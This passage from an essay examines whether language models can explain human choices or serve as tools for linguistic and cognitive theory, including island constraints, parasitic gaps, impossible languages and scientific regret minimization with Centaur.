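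The evidence also has to rule out the possibility that the model predicts the choice first and then makes up a reason. Researchers could check whether the reason still fits when they withhold the choice from the model or give it the wrong one. They could also test the model on simulated people whose choices follow a known rule, and see whether it identifies the rule. Where possible, Wang wants evidence beyond the choices, such as eye movements or response times.

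Some models write out their reasoning before they predict, and training can reward them when the prediction is correct. Wang considers this the best evidence so far but sees two problems with it. The written reasoning may not be what produced the model's answer, and even if it is, people may have reached the same choice through a different process. Studying the inside of the network can resolve only the first problem.

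One could object that people are unreliable about their reasons too. In a 2005 experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly swapped the photographs. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they preferred a face they had turned down. Wang answers that this is why psychologists don't simply trust people's own explanations, and sees no reason to be more lenient with a language model.

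Wang sets no numerical threshold for success, because the right test depends on the explanation. This leaves room for argument about when the evidence is good enough, but the same is true of theories that people write. If a model predicted that people would refuse the first bet and accept the second, gave loss aversion as the reason, and passed the tests for made-up reasons, it would count as explaining only choices between gambles like these, and would need separate evidence for moral decisions or bargaining.

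## What a language model can show without being a theory

Researchers can learn something from a language model even if it explains nothing about people. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues tested GPT-2's grammar in detail in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, without treating the network as a theory of how people handle language. Researchers still have to make a separate claim about people, but they can use the network to come up with that claim, work out what it implies, or test it.

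### A counterexample to a claim about learning

Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus is that children hear too little language to work out its grammar. In a strong form, the claim is that no learner without built-in grammar could acquire certain rules from what a child hears. This rules out every such learner, so a single network that learned those rules under those conditions would refute it, even if the network were unlike a child in every other way.

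The best-studied case concerns the link between fillers and gaps, which structures called islands can block. In "I know what the lion devoured yesterday", "what" is a filler linked to the gap after "devoured". Each needs the other, so English speakers reject both "I know that the lion devoured yesterday", which has a gap with no filler, and "I know what the lion devoured the gazelle yesterday", which has a filler with no gap. A filler and its gap can be far apart, as in "I know what the guide said his friend saw the lion devour last night". But English speakers reject "I know what the guide saw the lion that devoured last night", because the gap is inside an island. English has about a dozen kinds of island. Children are sensitive to some of them by age three, according to *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), although nobody tells them which sentences are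 impossible.

Lisa Pearl and Jon Sprouse had earlier written a program that learned, from speech directed at children, which kinds of phrase can lie between a filler and its gap. Its results broadly matched people's judgements. But the program needed sentences already divided into grammatical phrases, so it couldn't show that a learner without any grammar would succeed. *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability* (Wilcox, Futrell and Levy, 2021) used networks that received only text. The networks started with random weights, and engineers had used similar designs to model handwriting and the stock market.

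Wilcox and colleagues compared four versions of each sentence, with or without a filler and with or without a gap. If a network has learned the rule, "yesterday" right after "devoured" should have a much lower surprisal when the sentence began "I know what" than when it began "I know that". The reverse should hold for "the gazelle". Both effects should shrink inside an island, since no filler can go with a gap there. The networks learned the basic rule and applied it over long distances, and the effects shrank as expected in most of the islands. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that the argument from the poverty of the stimulus fails for this part of English.

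The standard for counting an island as learned was fairly low. *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?* (2018), an earlier study of the same kind, acknowledged that the strongest evidence would be the effect disappearing inside an island, but counted any significant reduction as learning. A speaker's outright rejection of a sentence seems to show more knowledge than a somewhat lower probability assigned by a network.

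Lan, Chemla and Katzir, in *Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, replied by testing the exceptions. "I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon" is ungrammatical because the gap after "talking to" is inside an island. Removing "you" leaves a second gap after "annoy" and makes the sentence acceptable. It now means that John's talking to a certain person will annoy that person. Linguists call the gap inside the island a parasitic gap because it depends on the second one. Lan and colleagues also tested sentences joined by "and" that need a gap in both halves.

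They gave seven language models thousands of these sentences and checked whether each model assigned a higher probability to "soon" than to "you" after "annoy". GPT-3 did so for 40.9% of the parasitic gaps, and did the equivalent for 71.6% of the sentences with "and". No other model got above 18.1% on the first kind or 30.1% on the second.

"You" is a very common word, which might have hidden what the models had learned. Lan and colleagues added an easier test, which measured only whether a filler moved the model towards "soon". Suppose "you" has a surprisal of 2 bits and "soon" 5 when there is a filler, and 1 and 9 when there isn't. "You" is more probable both times, but its advantage falls from 8 bits to 3, so the model passes. Nearly all the models did better on this test, but only GPT-3 and GPT-j did convincingly well, and their training text was equivalent to about 10,000 and 36,000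 years of what a child hears. Two models trained on Wikipedia, with about eight years' worth, did much worse.

Lan and colleagues added 200 simple sentences of the relevant kinds to the training text of one of the Wikipedia models and retrained it to find out whether the text or the network had caused the failure.

| Test | Original text | With the added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps: prefers the right word | 1.3% | 5.3% |
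| Parasitic gaps: filler moves it the right way | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Gaps in both halves: prefers the right word | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Gaps in both halves: filler moves it the right way | 56.7% | 97.2% |

The network could do much better with better text, which suggests that ordinary text contains too few useful examples. Lan and colleagues, who had time for only one training run, call this conclusion tentative. The added sentences also began much like the test sentences ("I know who John's…"), so the network may have learned something narrower than the rule. At 5.3%, it had clearly not mastered parasitic gaps.

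To refute the strong claim, a single network must have no built-in grammar, be trained on no more language than a child encounters, and learn the whole pattern. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 judges English parasitic gaps almost perfectly, but GPT-4 was trained on far more language than any child encounters. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* reports that models trained on 10 to 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, failed to learn two kinds of island under stricter tests. So the networks are a good counterexample for the basic link between fillers and gaps, which even small models learn, but not yet for the full set of rules.

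Even a completely successful network would leave open how children learn. They might be born with a grammar even if they could in principle do without it. The network's success would remove one reason for believing in that grammar without disproving it. It also wouldn't explain why the same islands recur across languages, a question that Wilcox and colleagues mostly set aside.

Using a network this way tests the claim, made by some linguists, that grammar is innate. Those linguists need to say beforehand what counts as built-in grammar and how much training text is fair. Otherwise they can explain away any success by saying that the network had a hidden bias or was trained on a few million words too many.

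### A stand-in for a theory that nobody has written down

Many researchers think that children learn language with few assumptions specific to language, but hardly anyone has turned this idea into a complete theory that can run on realistic amounts of text. Neural networks can run on that much text, so researchers can use them in place of the missing theory. Ziv and colleagues describe networks used in this way as proxies for "undisclosed theories". A proxy can help researchers judge whether a learner with few such assumptions would acquire a certain pattern from a certain body of text, and whether it would learn patterns that occur in the world's languages more easily than patterns that never do.

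Lan and colleagues would prefer a learner that searches through every possible grammar, or every possible Python program, for the one that best accounts for what it has heard. Such a learner could represent islands but would have no particular bias toward them. Existing programs of this kind can handle only very small samples of language, so Lan and colleagues use networks as a rough guide to what a better learner would do.

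How much a success or a failure tells us depends on how much text the network had.

| Training text | If the network learns the pattern | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| About as much as a child hears | The text probably contains enough evidence for a neutral learner | Either the text is too poor or the network is a weak learner |
| Thousands of times more | Little follows about children | A child's amount would probably not be enough for this network either |

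This is why Lan and colleagues give little weight to GPT-3's successes but take seriously the failures of models with huge training sets. A failure could still be due to the network's design. They answer that engineers have spent decades adjusting these designs to do well on language, so any hidden biases are more likely to help than to hurt. That is reasonable for common patterns but less convincing for parasitic gaps, which are so rare that they hardly affect the scores engineers were trying to improve. The retraining experiment is better evidence because it changed the training text and kept the design the same.

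There is also some doubt about which theory a network stands in for. Some of the experiments on impossible languages suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards rules that link nearby words. If so, it represents learners with that bias rather than learners in general. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether networks are free of relevant biases.

Here, the theory behind the network proxy forbids outcomes. One such theory is that children learn syntactic islands from some 50 million words, with no preference for linguistic rules over other rules. If the network is a good proxy and fails to learn islands, its failure counts against the theory. Those who believe the theory have to state it, and if they reject the network as a proxy, they should say which learner they would accept.

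### A system to experiment on

Futrell and Mahowald call language models "model systems", in roughly the sense that fruit flies are for genetics. They don't think the models replace linguistic theory, which in their view still gives the best description of which sentences people accept and how languages vary. They see the models as a source of hypotheses about how people might learn and represent what the theory describes.

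*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to critics, mentions an experiment that nobody could do with children. Some early networks trained to turn statements into questions wrongly learned to move the first "is" in sentences like Chomsky's example about the accordion. Kabir Ahuja and colleagues later trained networks on the same sentences to predict each next word instead, and these networks learned the correct rule, which is based on sentence structure. This suggests that children might get such questions right because they are constantly predicting what they will hear. The networks alone don't show anything about children, but someone could use the idea to make a claim that could easily be false, such as that children who are poor at predicting upcoming words will master these questions later.

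By changing the numbers in one part of the network and watching how its predictions change, researchers have also found that it handles several constructions with gaps in partly the same way. Futrell and Mahowald warn that a flexible enough method of interpretation can find structure that isn't there.

It is not obvious what finding a grammar inside a network would involve, so Futrell and Mahowald use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of "real patterns". On this view, a pattern is real if describing it helps us to predict and explain a system, even when it doesn't match any single part of that system. For example, most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, although few have thought about it and probably no particular item in their heads corresponds to the belief. We can still use people's beliefs to predict what they will say and do. Futrell and Mahowald think that the objects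 of linguistic theory, such as phrases and islands, may be real in the same way in both brains and networks.

Nefdt and Ladyman object that this gets the idea backwards. In the Game of Life, a standard example of real patterns, cells on a grid switch on and off according to a few simple rules, and complicated moving shapes emerge. The simple part is underneath, whereas in Futrell and Mahowald's picture a tidy grammar sits on top of a messy brain or network. Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are the better comparison. That seems right, since a pattern can be useful for prediction whether the system beneath it is simple or complicated.

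A more serious worry is that treating a grammar as a real pattern could protect it from evidence. If the grammar need not match any mechanism, failing to find it in a network or a brain can't count against it. Futrell and Mahowald ask for more when they discuss theories of meaning. They say that if formal structure is at the core of linguistic competence, it should be recoverable from systems that have the competence. The two positions are compatible only if someone says what would count as recovering the structure. A rule about islands still rules out speakers accepting certain sentences. Linguists supply that prohibition and can test it without a network.

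Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, natural languages, propose a longer programme of experiments:

1. Collect possible and impossible languages. Any language that people speak counts as possible. The impossible ones range from languages with no predictable structure to close relatives of real languages.
2. Train models on matched pairs of the two.
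3. Work out which biases explain the results, and state a linking hypothesis that connects them with people.
4. Change the design, the training text or the objective so that the models separate the two groups better, then return to step 2.

For step 4, they suggest weakening the models' memory. A model that could not look back at the exact words of a long text might favour rules linking nearby words, as human languages do. This assumes that the model's memory corresponds in some way to a person's.

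Repeating steps 2 to 4 on the same languages risks fitting the model's design to those languages. A model that eventually separated them all would then be weak evidence of anything, because it had been adjusted until it did. Kallini and Potts hope to use such models as evidence about languages whose status is unknown, but they would first need to test the models on pairs not used in the tuning. They also accept that a simple program for sorting languages could in principle play the same role as a language model. So separating the languages isn't enough, and most of the value lies in step 3.

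A researcher might claim that people find long-distance rules hard because they quickly forget the exact words. If so, adults learning an invented language should have much less trouble with such rules when the whole sentence stays visible. If they had just as much trouble, the claim would be wrong, however well the model with the weaker memory had done.

### A benchmark for finding theories

When a simple model of behaviour fails to predict someone's choice, either the model is missing something or the choice was unpredictable. A strong predictor can help tell which. Suppose the simple model gives a choice a 50% probability. If a much better predictor also gives it 50%, there may be nothing more to find, but if it gives 95%, the simple model is missing a pattern.

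Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths turned this into a method in 2020 and called it scientific regret minimization. It works roughly as follows:

1. Take the most accurate predictor available, even if nobody understands it.
2. Fit a readable model to the same choices.
3. Pick out the choices that the predictor expected and the readable model did not.
4. Look for what they have in common, and change the readable model to include it.
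5. Repeat until the gap is small, then test the result on new data.

Training the predictor used to require a very large dataset from the same kind of experiment. Binz and colleagues instead used Centaur, which had already learned from many experiments, to apply the method to a small study in which people chose between two products. Four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, had rated each product as good or bad.

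They first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, to explain the participants' choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more good ratings, and follow the most reliable expert only when there is a tie. Binz and colleagues wrote this rule as a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion,

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L,

where k is the number of adjustable values and L is the probability that the model gives to the data. Lower is better. The rule beat the three strategies that the original study had considered, with a score of 181.7, but Centaur scored 72.5.

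In every choice that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, people had chosen the product with fewer good ratings when a more reliable expert favoured it. Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict order of the two steps with a weighted average, and the score fell to 71.7, about the same as Centaur's.

A simplified version shows what changed. Let b be 1 if the best expert favours product A and −1 if that expert favours B, and let d be the number of good ratings for A minus the number for B. People choose A when

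0.6b + 0.4d

is above zero. If only the best expert likes A and two others like B, the total is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so they choose A. If all three others like B, it is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and they choose B. The original rule implied B both times. The new one forbids people from siding with the best expert against three others but not against two.

The researchers supply this statement about people, and it no longer depends on Centaur, so Centaur's failure to forget long lists of digits, for example, isn't evidence against the statement. But Binz and colleagues changed the rule after seeing where it had failed, so its final score partly reflects fitting, and new participants would provide a better test. The method also depends on how Centaur makes its predictions. Some of Centaur's accuracy comes from people's tendency to repeat their last response, and a researcher could mistake that tendency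 for something about how people weigh ratings. And if Centaur and the simple model both miss a pattern, comparing them won't reveal it.

Language models can now do more of this work. *Addressing Longstanding Challenges in Cognitive Science with Language Models* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) describes a system that gives language models a task description and some participants' data, and asks them to propose a computational model of the participants. The system scores each proposal on held-out data, and the language models use the scores to revise their proposals. In studies of decision making, learning, planning and working memory, the resulting models often matched or beat established ones, and some differed from any existing model. Another group wrote dozens of possible reasons for a choice as explicit rules, then used a language model to match participants' explanations to the rules. This method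 predicted the participants' choices better than classical models such as prospect theory.

When a search uses held-out scores to revise proposed models, the resulting model still needs a test on data the search did not use. Wulff and Mata also worry that easy formalization will produce many models that look precise but are theoretically weak. A short program can contain a line that raises its score without representing anything in human cognition. Before the program can serve as a theory, someone has to specify which lines describe cognitive processes and which are there for convenience. A language model could write this specification too, and experiments on people could then refute it.
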